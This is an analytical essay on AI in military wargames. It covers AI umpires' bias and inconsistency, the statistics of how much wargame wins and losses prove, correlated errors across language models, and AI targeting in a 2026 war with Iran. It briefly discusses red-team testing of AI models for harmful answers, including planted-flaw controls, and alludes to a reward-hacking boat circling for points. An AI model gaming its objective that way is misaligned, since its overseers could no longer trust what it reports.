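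Somebody also has to find the trawler, which would appear in about two of the 1,000 runs. Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026) lists choosing which runs deserve a senior person's time as one of the jobs that AI makes harder. Sorting the runs by result would help, since a plan that usually gets ten ships through but twice gets only five through is worth a look. The article, by a practitioner who thinks AI already makes a decent Red cell, adds that players quickly lose interest if nobody can explain why Red made a move.

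Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever match a professional in matrix games, in which players argue for what their actions should achieve. Human players forget things, hold grudges against the facilitator and prefer some players to others. Real decision-makers do much the same, she argues, so a game without these flaws is less realistic. League and Dawson reply in effect that organisers can write a background into a model's prompt, and that human players have quirks no experiment can control. The models in *Human vs. Machine* failed to reflect players' backgrounds, which supports Cohen, but those models date from 2024 or earlier. She offers little evidence for her broader prediction about future models.

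How much this objection matters depends on the purpose of the game. Panda and Reddie hold that games played only by models are informative about models and not about people, which is a serious problem for anyone trying to predict how a government would act in a crisis. But a navy looking for weaknesses in a plan doesn't need Red to be human. The Go program that found the ring attack played nothing like a person, yet a person then learned to use the attack. An automated Red could search for weaknesses in the same way, and officers could then judge whether a real enemy could exploit them. The navy couldn't use such a search to estimate how often a real enemy would do so, because that depends on human behavior, including the effects of grudges and bad memories.

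People are also better placed than models to notice when the game itself is wrong. Turn Zero describes Red players who interrupt with a counter-option, which opens up a new line of play. It treats moves that other players dismiss with "that would never happen" as valuable, provided somebody writes them down. When a model plays 1,000 games overnight, nobody is there to notice such moves and record them.

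### Umpires that change their minds

*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) takes up Stephen Downes-Martin's argument that the umpire is "the dominant player" in a wargame, because the umpire controls what everyone else takes to be true.

Epstein reviews research that has found several biases in AI judges. The order of two answers can change the verdict, and judges also tend to give higher scores to longer answers and to text like their own. These last two biases could favour a planning tool that writes long, fluent orders over an officer who writes three lines, particularly if the umpire runs on the same model as the tool. Copying all orders into one short form, as in the strait design, would help, as would choosing an umpire from another developer.

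An umpire might also favour a country. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of bias in models' answers about international conflicts, checked its own AI judge for this bias by rescoring everything with a judge from another model family, hiding the countries' names and comparing the scores with human ratings. The conclusions held, and hiding the names made little difference. This is encouraging, but the judge was comparing written answers. In a wargame, a map of the strait and a list of ship classes would reveal the countries even if their names were hidden.

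Epstein's own experiment measured how consistent AI umpires are. He had them rule again on 378 actions from nine games of a cyber-incident exercise in which the players followed a script, using the same die rolls. A player states the odds that an action will succeed. The umpire then sets a target number, and the action succeeds if the roll of a 20-sided die, plus or minus a modifier, reaches the target. In one case, the player claimed a 60% chance of success and the die showed 10. Under the rulebook, the target was 9 and the modifier was +2, so the action succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely, set a target of 12 with no modifier, so the action failed.

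The table gives the share of outcomes that changed when the same judge ruled again, and when a different judge ruled.

| Change | Judge adjusts the rulebook's number | Judge sets the number alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 rules again | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro rules again | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Gemini replaces Opus | 7.7% | 17.5% |

How much freedom the umpire had made more difference than which model it was. An umpire that ruled freely would change the outcomes of about six of a game's 42 actions if it ruled on them again. Switching to a different model raised the share of changed outcomes by only about three percentage points beyond what the umpires' own inconsistency would produce, and nine games are too few to be sure of even that.

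Most of these changes did not show in the totals. A panel of four AI judges overturned 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes rose by only 8 because the changes went in both directions. An organiser who checked whether the umpire was too generous overall would have found nothing wrong. But at the strait, one reversed ruling on whether Blue recognises the decoys could decide the game. One of the exercise's published findings rested on 15 rulings, and most of the AI umpires changed how often that finding appeared.

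Epstein claims only consistency, not correctness. His rulebook sets the target for the die roll from the odds the player states. A claim of 90% gives a target of 3, which the die reaches 90% of the time, and a claim of 50% gives a target of 11, which it reaches half the time. Before any adjustment for the arguments on each side, the rule in effect grants whatever odds the player claims. In a test of planning software, that would reward a tool for being overconfident. Such a test needs tables that don't depend on the player's claims, like those used in traditional rigid umpiring.

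Low-tech methods are difficult for AI umpires to rule on because the tables seldom cover them. The umpire then has no number to adjust and must rule freely, and Epstein's judges were least consistent when they ruled freely.

### Remedies from human umpiring

Epstein borrows most of his remedies from wargaming handbooks. Organisers should settle how much freedom the umpire has before they choose a model, and have somebody who didn't write the rules audit the record of rulings. They can use a panel of judges and take the median of their estimates, so that one eccentric judge has little effect. Judges should be able to answer "not sure", and organisers should record a refusal to rule as a refusal, not as a failed move. (In a small trial run, Epstein had a judge refuse on safety grounds, which could happen often in a game about war.)

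A panel dilutes the influence of any single judge. Removing one of the four judges and recalculating the median changed 3.8% of outcomes. But the spread of the judges' estimates didn't show which rulings were fragile, so organisers have to find those by asking for the same ruling several times. If the decoys fool Blue in three rulings out of five, a person who knows about sensors should decide, and the report should state that the outcome depended on that decision. Turn Zero also recommends that a person make the final call, because somebody has to defend it when a senior player objects in front of everyone.

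The worst arrangement would be to use one model for the planning tool, Red and the umpire. Red would miss whatever the tool misses, and if a human player suggested blocking the channel with a trawler, the umpire might well rule that it wouldn't work. Using models from different developers should help, though they learn from many of the same texts and may miss some of the same things. There is little evidence on whether they do. In the study by Solopova and colleagues, the six models' choices had an agreement score of 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement, and adding the students lowered it only to 0.39.

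## How much does a wargame result prove?

In one game at the strait, Blue loses seven of its twelve merchant ships to Red's drifting trawler. If analysts can trace the loss to the plan rather than to a faulty table of odds, the navy knows that a plan made with its tool can fail this way, and later victories won't change that. A victory shows only that one plan beat one Red team once, and another team might still have thought of the trawler.

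But a loss proves only that such a loss is possible. If Blue loses one game out of ten, that record is reasonably consistent with loss rates from about 0.5% to 39%. The overall record may even support the tool. The sound and unsound tools imagined earlier lose 10% and 70% of free games, so one loss in ten favours the sound tool by about 2,800 to 1. The navy should fix the weakness that the loss exposed, but it should also have more confidence in the tool than it did before the games.

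Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares a clean record with a single failure in safety tests of AI models. Suppose a model gives harmful answers either 1% or 0.5% of the time, and a tester tries 520 prompts. A clean record carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful answer, because at those rates even one harmful answer suggests that the model is the safer one. The worse model would have given about five. The order reverses when harm is rarer. If the possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, one harmful answer carries 1.7 times as much evidence as a clean record. By Kaur's formula, the crossover for a series of ten wargames comes at a loss rate of about 7%. If the navy is worried about a tool that loses more often than that, ten wins are stronger evidence than one loss in ten would be.

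### What a run of wins rules out

If Blue's true loss rate is *p*, its chance of winning *n* independent games in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper bound at the loss rate that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Games won, with none lost | 95% upper bound on the loss rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |

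So after ten straight wins, the navy still can't rule out losing a quarter of its games. (The 95% describes the method. If testers use it many times, the true loss rate will exceed the bound in at most 5% of cases.)

A few games can still help show whether a tool is very bad. A tool that loses 70% of its games would win three in a row only 2.7% of the time, so three straight wins are fairly good evidence that the tool isn't that bad. They don't help much in distinguishing a good tool from a mediocre one.

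The formula applies only to independent games, and wargames often aren't independent. If three staffs play ten games each, games by the same staff tend to have similar results. Kaur gives a standard correction, which divides the number of games by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of games per staff and *ρ* measures how alike one staff's results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If *ρ* is only 0.1, the 30 games count as about 16 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 9.5% to roughly 17%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation.

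It's even easier to overcount Red's attempts. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, adjusting each one based on the last answer, has run one trial, not a hundred. By the same reasoning, a Red team that spends three days trying 40 tricks on a copy of the planning tool, without success, has made one failed search. Counting the tricks as 40 wins for Blue would give an upper bound of 7% on Red's success rate, but the bound for a single failed search is 95%.

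Even a correct bound applies only to opponents like those who played. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, gives the same formula and warns that it doesn't establish robustness to changed conditions. In war, those conditions include the enemy. Suppose one Red team in 100 would think of the trawler, and that the trawler always works. Blue would lose 1% of its games against randomly chosen teams, and would more likely than not win 59 in a row. But it would lose every game to a commander who had heard of the trick. Similarly, KataGo went years without a known exploit but was still vulnerable to a player who had learned the ring attack.

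### How many Red teams?

If one search counts as one trial, the obvious remedy is to have more teams search. If each team has a 20% chance of finding a particular weakness, the chance that at least one of *k* teams finds it is 1 − 0.8ᵏ, which is 67% for five teams and about 96% for fourteen. If the weakness is more obscure and each team has only a 5% chance, fourteen teams find it about half the time, and reaching 95% takes 59 teams.

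This assumes that the teams think independently. Suppose they all consist of naval officers with the same training, who look for only half of the tool's weaknesses, and each team has a 40% chance of finding any one of those. A single team still finds 20% of all the weaknesses on average, but five teams find 46%, and fourteen or even a hundred find about 50%. If the navy used five naval teams and five teams of smugglers, journalists or coastguard officers who looked for exactly the other half, the ten teams would find 92%.

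White should therefore keep the teams from discussing the game with each other until all of them have finished. The drawback is that teams can't build on each other's attempts. One compromise is to run ten teams separately and then give an eleventh the full list of what they tried.

The 20% is invented, and nobody knows the real figure for any planning tool. For AI safety tests, Kaur suggests a positive control, which means trying the same attack on a model that testers know to be capable of the harm. A navy could ask the vendor for a copy of its tool with a planted flaw, such as treating unsearched waters as empty. White would give this copy to some of the Red teams without telling them. If eight out of ten teams find the planted flaw, then finding nothing wrong with the real tool is some evidence that it is sound, but if only one does, it is very little evidence. Planted flaws may be easier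 to find than natural ones, though, so this check probably overstates how well the teams find natural flaws.

How much a result proves also depends on how often Red beats a sound tool. In one of Kaur's examples, an attack succeeds against 90% of flawed models and 10% of sound ones, so a failed attack cuts the odds that the model is flawed to a ninth of their previous value. If the attack also succeeds against 85% of sound models, a failed attack reduces those odds by only a third. A Red team may be very skilled, but if it beats nearly every staff, with or without the tool, its results reveal little about the tool.

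### What a comparison costs

Comparing results with and without the tool takes far more games. Suppose staffs lose 60% of their games without the tool and 30% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, the navy would need about 84 games, half with the tool and half without.

Significance is the accepted risk of a false alarm. At 5%, if the tool made no difference at all, the test would still report one in 5% of cases. Power is the chance of detecting a difference that really exists. At 80%, the navy would miss the tool's benefit one time in five. For these two settings, a common approximation for the number of games in each arm is:

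n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With loss rates of 60% and 30%, this formula gives just over 39 games in each arm, and a slightly more careful one gives 42. Smaller benefits take many more games to detect because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates. Detecting a fall from 60% to 45% takes about 173 games in each arm.

Playing 84 games with 18 people for two days each would take 3,024 person-days, or roughly a year's work for 12 people. The nine-game design for the strait has three games in each arm. Suppose the staffs lost all three games without the tool and none with it. If the tool made no difference, chance would split three losses that unevenly 10% of the time, so even the most extreme result possible would not be statistically significant at the 5% level.

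Testers can run fewer games if they stop once the result is clear enough. *Physical AI* describes a way to do this when comparing robot controllers, which cut the number of trials by up to 32% at the same error rates. Scoring each game by the number of ships that arrive also reduces the number of games needed, because a count carries more information than a win or a loss.

A navy could instead put an upper bound on its loss rate with the tool, which takes fewer trials than comparing the tool with paper maps. Kaur calculates that 299 prompts without a harmful answer are enough to put a model's harm rate below 1%, while detecting that a new model has halved a 1% rate takes about 3,679 prompts for each model. A navy that can run only 30 games may do better to play them all with the tool, though it couldn't then claim that the tool beats paper maps.

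### Passing once and passing every time

A staff would use its planning tool many times in a campaign, so a high score on single attempts can be misleading. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 language models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four slightly different versions that test the same skill, and each model answered every question six times. The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers. The top five averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure. Small gaps between models also widened, with Claude Opus 5.5 trailing GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and 29.4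 on the stricter measure.

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been random, its 97.8% accuracy on single tries would have given it 16 right answers in a row on only 70% of questions. It did so on 92.4%, because it got nearly all the questions right every time and a few wrong every time. Changing a question slightly can therefore reveal much more about such a model than repeating it, which reveals almost nothing new. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models got the same version wrong, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three versions together produced only 11 failures. A tester who used only one of those three would have concluded that nearly every model could do the task.

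A navy that can run 30 games should vary the scenario instead of playing the same one 30 times. It could move the headquarters, rename the islands or swap the convoy's cargo, and check whether the tool's plan changes when it shouldn't.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so their figures don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, let alone in planning. But 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, and extra reasoning time helped much less with those than with text. Tools that use a general-purpose model to count launchers in a satellite image may therefore be unreliable, though detectors built for that one job may behave differently.

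### Do thousands of AI-played games solve the problem?

Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026) argues that thousands of cheap AI runs blur the line between a wargame and an experiment. If a planning tool wins 1,000 games without a loss, the 95% upper confidence bound on its loss rate is about 0.3%. That bound may hold for games against the same model with the same prompt, but it doesn't carry over to other opponents, because repeated runs of one model don't show how different Red teams would play.

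An experiment described in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) shows how little games played by language models can vary. Each of two players picks a number from 11 to 20 and receives that many points, plus 20 more for picking exactly one less than the other player. People chose a wide range of numbers, with a median of 17, while language models almost always chose 19 or 20. A program tested against those models would face almost only two strategies, no matter how many games it played.

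Errors also repeat from one answer to the next. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough estimates of unknown quantities. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.91, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. The correlation between the errors of two different models was lower but still substantial, at 0.37 to 0.60.

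Using a mixture of models helps, but less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another. A panel of *k* judges has roughly *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent votes, where *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With *r* at 0.39, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and a panel of any size would stay below 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

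Better models may make shared errors a bigger problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of exam questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against the 33% expected by chance. This agreement was higher among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

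People aren't fully independent either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, fourteen people with a correlation of 0.2 count as about four independent ones, and fourteen models with a correlation of 0.77 count as little more than one. These correlations come from forecasting, which is a different task from looking for weaknesses, but the 96% for fourteen Red teams is probably too optimistic for real teams of people or models.

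Shared errors do more damage to a vote than to a search, however. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered multiple-choice questions, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. A panel of umpires needs the majority to be right, whereas a search for weaknesses needs only one model to think of the trawler, since White can then play it out and see whether it works. A mixed group of models should therefore be more useful as Red teams than as umpires. The 98.4% overstates how well they would search, though, because some models may have guessed the right answer from the choices listed, and Red would have to think of the trawler without a list.

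In a large AI-played study, the number of models matters as well as the number of games. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) covers 3,604 games of a dispute over Greenland, with 108,120 recorded actions, but only eight models played them. For a claim about how language models in general behave, the sample size is closer to eight than to 3,604. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) includes a useful check of whether the result holds when each model is left out in turn. This can reveal a finding that depends on one unusual model, but not a blind spot that all the models share.

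A planning tool's test of its own plan is weaker evidence still, because the tool also has to supply the opponent's moves. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) describes models that could try out a line of play in Chinese chess before making a move. In 49.3% of 1,677 cases, the real defender's reply differed from the one the model had supplied. Some of the supplied replies may have been just as good as the real ones, but in those cases the model had tested its plan against a reply the defender didn't play.

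Turn Zero recommends many quick AI runs to explore a problem, followed by a few well-designed human games on the branches that matter. That seems right as long as the branches aren't chosen from the AI runs alone. At least one human team should start without seeing the AI runs, or the players will miss the same possibilities the models missed.

### Raising questions instead of measuring rates

Many wargamers would object that this arithmetic misses the purpose of a game. Ellison and Shepherd, in *Might Wargaming be Another Instance*, regard wargames as immersive thought experiments in which players come to understand a conflict and act on that understanding. On this view, a game is valid if the players' decisions reflect how they understood the situation. It needn't give the same result twice, because another player, or the same player on another day, may understand the situation differently.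 A staff that has never considered what happens if the channel is blocked learns something important from a single game that raises the question, and playing 58 more games wouldn't improve the question.

This is a strong argument for playing wargames even when there are too few to measure anything, but it doesn't justify claiming that a tool works after a single win. The practitioners' standard is enough if a navy wants a game to raise a question. To learn how often its tool fails, the navy has to accept the statistician's standard or find another method.

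Turn Zero, a practitioner's site, points out that a fair amount of what wargamers call best practice was really about cost. They ran one game with one group because they couldn't afford more. Even the questions a single game raises depend on luck. If a Red team has a 20% chance of thinking of the trawler, about four in five navies that play only one game will miss it.

### Which decisions can a result support?

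The table lists evidence from weaker to stronger, although the order depends partly on the question. For example, one loss traced to a particular flaw is stronger evidence about whether that flaw exists than 59 wins are.

| Evidence | Decision it can support |
|---|---|
| An anecdote, or a game without a full record | Whether to run a proper test |
| One recorded free game that Blue wins | Whether to go on testing |
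| One loss traced to the tool or its use | Warning staffs and looking for a fix |
| The same loss in replays with other dice, staffs and assumptions | Paying for the fix and restricting the tool until it works |
| A series of games against several independent Red teams | Limited use against similar opponents, with the upper bound stated |
| Enough games with and without the tool | Adopting it in place of the present method |
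| The same findings from another organisation, with its own players and combat model | Wide use, with continued testing |

Independent replication ranks highest because it can catch errors that repetition can't. If White's table makes decoys too convincing, Red will keep winning with decoys however many times the game is repeated. Another organisation with its own table might get a different result, and so might one that has no stake in the tool. A second team that borrows the first team's table and umpires is mostly repeating the game.

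Anderson and Dilegge, in War on the Rocks, would forbid the word "validation" until after the war is won, though they accept that a series of games may fully discredit a bad concept. That rule is sensible for press releases but too strict for a buyer, because a series of games can support a limited claim, such as a loss rate below 10% against opponents of a stated kind. The claim applies only to the version of the software that was tested. After an update, the navy has to show that the old results still apply, perhaps by replaying the saved games, or begin a new series of games.

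The amount of evidence needed depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do, and Kaur derives a threshold from that harm. If trusting a bad tool is 100 times as harmful as delaying a good one, the odds that the tool is bad should fall below 1 to 100 before anyone uses it. If a navy starts with even odds that the tool is bad, and a good tool loses 10% of games while a bad one loses 70%, five straight wins are enough. If the bad tool loses only 20%, it takes 40 straight wins, and even a good tool would do that only 1.5% of the time. The navy would then have to plan a much longer series that allows some losses, and decide before the first game how many to allow.

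## Do wargame findings hold up in war?

A navy that adopts a planning tool after a series of wargames will find out in war whether the games' findings were right. War is a useful check because the games' organisers don't control it. In a game, the umpires can give armed boats a 30% chance of hitting a ship, but that number has no effect on how often real boats hit, and a real enemy can try something new without an umpire's permission.

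War is also a poor experiment because it happens only once, so nobody can see how the same campaign would have gone without the tool. Many causes act together, and governments keep the records secret. CBS News' *Trump administration calls itself the most transparent* reports that the public was getting less information about the war with Iran as it entered its sixth month.

Even a clear outcome may be weak evidence about a tool. Suppose, to use invented figures, that Iran would disrupt shipping in 90% of wars against a staff with a sound planning tool and in 95% against a staff with an unsound one. Disruption would then raise the odds that the tool is unsound by only about 6% (0.95 / 0.9 ≈ 1.06).

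### The campaign and the strait

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis (O'Connor, 2026), contrasts that start with the situation nine months later, when Iran was still attacking tankers and US forces in the region. The headline is harsher on AI than the article, where former officials say the software largely did what its makers had programmed it to do.

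O'Connor says the total reached 13,000 targets after one month, but The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that it took 38 days, at about 340 targets a day. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven also generated courses of action for the units that carried out the strikes. Those plans covered how to hit a target and did not address how to keep a strait open.

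It is less clear how far AI chose the targets. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helped identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said the campaign, Operation Epic Fury, had met its military objectives in under 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region. But ships still could not pass freely through the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's traded oil before the war. On 4 May, Cooper announced that US forces had opened a passage through the strait while blockading Iran's own trade (CENTCOM, 2026). CBS News' *CENTCOM chief tells senators Iran's hold on Strait of Hormuz has weakened* reports that he later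 told senators US forces had destroyed more than 90% of Iran's 8,000 naval mines, which could still leave several hundred if the estimate of 8,000 was right.

US forces bombed the area around the strait again for two weeks in July. O'Connor writes that Cooper then reported the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". The original report, Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026), applies this only to the July campaign's targets. Cooper also said that 20% of the targets designated for Epic Fury had not been struck, and that a return to major combat could finish them. Without such a return, he saw no point in continuing the bombing.

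The July list had been exhausted, but by the end of August Central Command had drawn up a plan for limited strikes to stop Iran from rebuilding the radars and missiles it used against ships, according to Axios' *Trump weighing limited strikes against Iran to curb Hormuz attacks* (2026).

Traffic in the strait is still far below normal, though nobody knows exactly how far. Bloomberg's *Hormuz Tanker Traffic Rises This Month Even as Attacks Increase* (2026) gives a weekly average of more than 26 tanker crossings a day for most of November, slightly more than in October. EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline*, from 3 December, cites a naval information centre that counts ships of all types, but only those with their tracking transponders on. Its 6% figure is about eight ships a day, compared with a pre-war average of 138. Part of the gap between the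 two reports may be a real fall since mid-November, but many crews also cross with their transponders off. Like Red's radio silence in 2002, this is a free way to avoid detection, and it hides the ships from analysts as well as from Iran.

### The school at Minab

The strongest evidence that AI itself failed comes from the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab on the first day of the war. Amnesty International (2026) used video, satellite images and three independent sources to conclude that an air strike hit the school that morning. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had been inside its perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. Just Security summarises evidence that the missile was American: a geolocated video shows a Tomahawk hitting the base on the same day, experts thought the fragments matched a Tomahawk, and no other country in the war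 is known to use Tomahawks.

The death toll is uncertain. O'Connor gives 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian officials quoted by Reuters (2026) said 168 children died, and Breaking Defense put the total death toll at 175 or more. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, although Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so everything known about the cause comes from unnamed officials.

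Accounts of AI's part in the Minab school strike have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that ordinary human error probably was. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported much the same, and added that the site had probably long been on a target list. In July, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, although the target-development software contained alerts about it.

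By September the reports did blame reliance on AI, along with bad intelligence. The Decoder explains that an analyst had noticed in 2019 that the building had become a school, but recorded this in a tool not linked to the official target database. CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, adds that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence.

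These accounts are mostly compatible. People left a wrong entry in the database, and other people assumed that the software would catch it. If so, the staff relied on a check that Maven wasn't performing, more than they accepted a bad recommendation from it. The July and September reports are harder to reconcile on whether the staff saw any warnings. The alerts may have been in different software, or too general for anyone to connect them with this site.

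This required no deception by anyone in Iran, so a clever Red team alone would not have exposed it in a game. White would have had to put some outdated entries in Blue's database, place schools and hospitals on the map, and record which entries Blue rechecked. If White had given Blue a database that matched the map, the staff's mistaken trust in it would have done no harm.

Central Command, the Pentagon and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes upgrades that reassess old intelligence and flag inconsistencies. The software still can't correct the official database. The changes suggest that the missing check mattered, but they don't prove that the check would have saved the school.

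The strike on the school in Minab doesn't explain the course of the war, though. A perfect database would have prevented it, but Iran would still have had the same coast, drones and mines.

### Decoys in Ukraine

Failures that wasted bombs would be much harder to see from outside than failures that killed civilians. The Pentagon has not published how many of the 13,000 targets were decoys or empty buildings, so the public can't tell how well Maven's detection worked in Iran.

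Ukraine offers better data, because drone crews there fly thousands of missions and can compare results from week to week. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone maker's estimate that automatic targeting picks up fewer than half of targets because of camouflage. Like the zebra-striped trucks, this supports the idea that cheap concealment works against automated detection in war. But it is one company's estimate, with no comparison figure for the same vehicles uncovered, so some of the misses might be due to distance, poor light or a bad camera.

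White could not copy even a reliable detection rate from Ukraine straight into the table for the strait game. A small drone has seconds to recognise a truck with one cheap camera, while a headquarters can compare satellite images taken over several weeks. The Ukraine rate is therefore a poor starting point for a game about a naval staff, though a reasonable one for a game about drones. White could at least run the strait game with a detection rate of 50% and see whether Blue's plan still works.

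### Were the goals wrong?

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, gives a different explanation in O'Connor's article. He argues that Maven's users set it to produce as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders then mistook speed and scale for victory. This is the same problem as the boat that circled for points, except that here people chose what to maximize.

The events of July fit his argument well. Cooper reported that the strikes had badly damaged Iran's ability to attack ships, but ships were still not moving normally, and in the same advice he called further strikes of that kind pointless.

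The comparison between wargames and this war can be taken too far, because reopening the strait was not always the goal. *Trump considers "winding down" Iran war without opening Hormuz Strait* (Axios, 2026) reports that in March President Trump was considering ending the war without reopening it. If the aim of Epic Fury was to destroy missiles and ships, the campaign may have done what its commanders intended, and the mistake lay in what the president asked of it. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes how, under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser considers whether it should. Maven helps mostly with finding and striking targets, and speeding up that work can leave less time for the policy adviser.

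A better goal might not have produced a better result either. When a senator asked whether the military could open the strait again, Cooper replied, "We just did it last week." Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reports that US forces had escorted two American-flagged ships through, which is very weak evidence that the navy could have restored traffic to 138 ships a day.

### Would it have happened without AI?

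The US would probably have had much of the same trouble against Iran without AI decision support. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said that Iran had given up the conventional fight at the start because it knew it would lose. It used thousands of very cheap drones instead, apparently without AI. A US staff working with paper maps would have faced the same drones in the same narrow waters, and shipowners would have worried about the same insurance bills.

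Running out of useful targets isn't new. O'Connor compares Cooper's report with remarks made before Maven existed, by General Curtis LeMay during the Korean War and Donald Rumsfeld during the war in Afghanistan. In both wars, US forces had far more firepower than their enemies.

AI may still have influenced the war indirectly. Kane and Chaudhry put the opening tempo at more than double that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A president who hears of 1,000 targets in a day might expect a quick victory and plan less for a long closure of the strait. This is plausible, but proving it would require records of what the president and his advisers expected, which are not public.

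Geography and cheap weapons explain most of the disruption to shipping in the strait. The emphasis on targets explains why the military could report success while that disruption continued. Neither explanation depends on Maven having ranked its targets badly. The failure of AI is a poor explanation for the state of the strait, although reliance on AI may have contributed to the deaths at Minab.

### How closely did the war follow the 2002 scenario?

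Just Security and *Trump's War on Iraq*, an Old Salt Blog post whose title names the wrong country, both compare the war to Millennium Challenge 2002. The war does resemble the exercise, but less closely than it first appears.

| | Millennium Challenge 2002 | War of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oil shipments | Red's interference started the crisis | The disruption followed the attack on Iran |
| First strike | Red | United States and Israel |
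| Red's main weapons | Cruise missiles, with small boats in support | Cheap drones, missiles and, by Iran's account, mines |
| Main targets | Blue's warships | Tankers and US forces in the region |
| Blue's losses | Between 4 and 19 ships, within minutes | 23 dead by late November |
| Supplies | The game largely ignored them | A shortage of interceptors worried US commanders |
| Duration | Three weeks, with a reset | More than nine months, with pauses |
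| Blue's planning aid | A database that people compiled by hand | Maven, with AI |

*270 days, 23 U.S. dead, 2 carriers* (The Delaware Dispatch, 2026) reports 23 American dead, too few for anything like the sinking of a fleet, which is the part of the exercise that people remember best. General Van Riper opened with a surprise attack on warships, whereas Iran has mostly worn down merchant shipping, which takes less skill and can go on for months.

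The cost of ammunition was one of two things White kept out of the exercise that turned out to matter. In July the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that a shortage of air-defence interceptors could make it harder to protect US forces and allies, according to Axios. The exercise could not have revealed this problem because it let Blue fire Harpoon missiles at whaleboats at no cost.

The other was mines, which White refused to let Van Riper lay while the fleet was on its way. In late November Iran claimed that several tankers had hit mines. The US military insisted that the shipping lanes in the southern strait were clear, and The Delaware Dispatch found no independent confirmation of Iran's claims. Even a false claim helps Iran, because shipowners and insurers have to decide whether to believe it. No shipowners or insurers played in the 2002 exercise. In the strait game, White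 could add a cell of shipowners who may refuse to sail, and let Red announce mines it hasn't laid.

### Who expected a long closure?

The Modern War Institute at West Point points out that planners already knew the strait mattered. In *Closing Time*, a 2008 article in *International Security*, the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge estimated that Iran could halt or impede traffic for a month or more by combining mines, anti-ship missiles and air defences, and that attempts to reopen the strait would probably escalate into large air and naval operations. She used maps, weapons data and historical comparisons rather than a wargame, which shows that a navy doesn't always need a game to find a weakness like this one.

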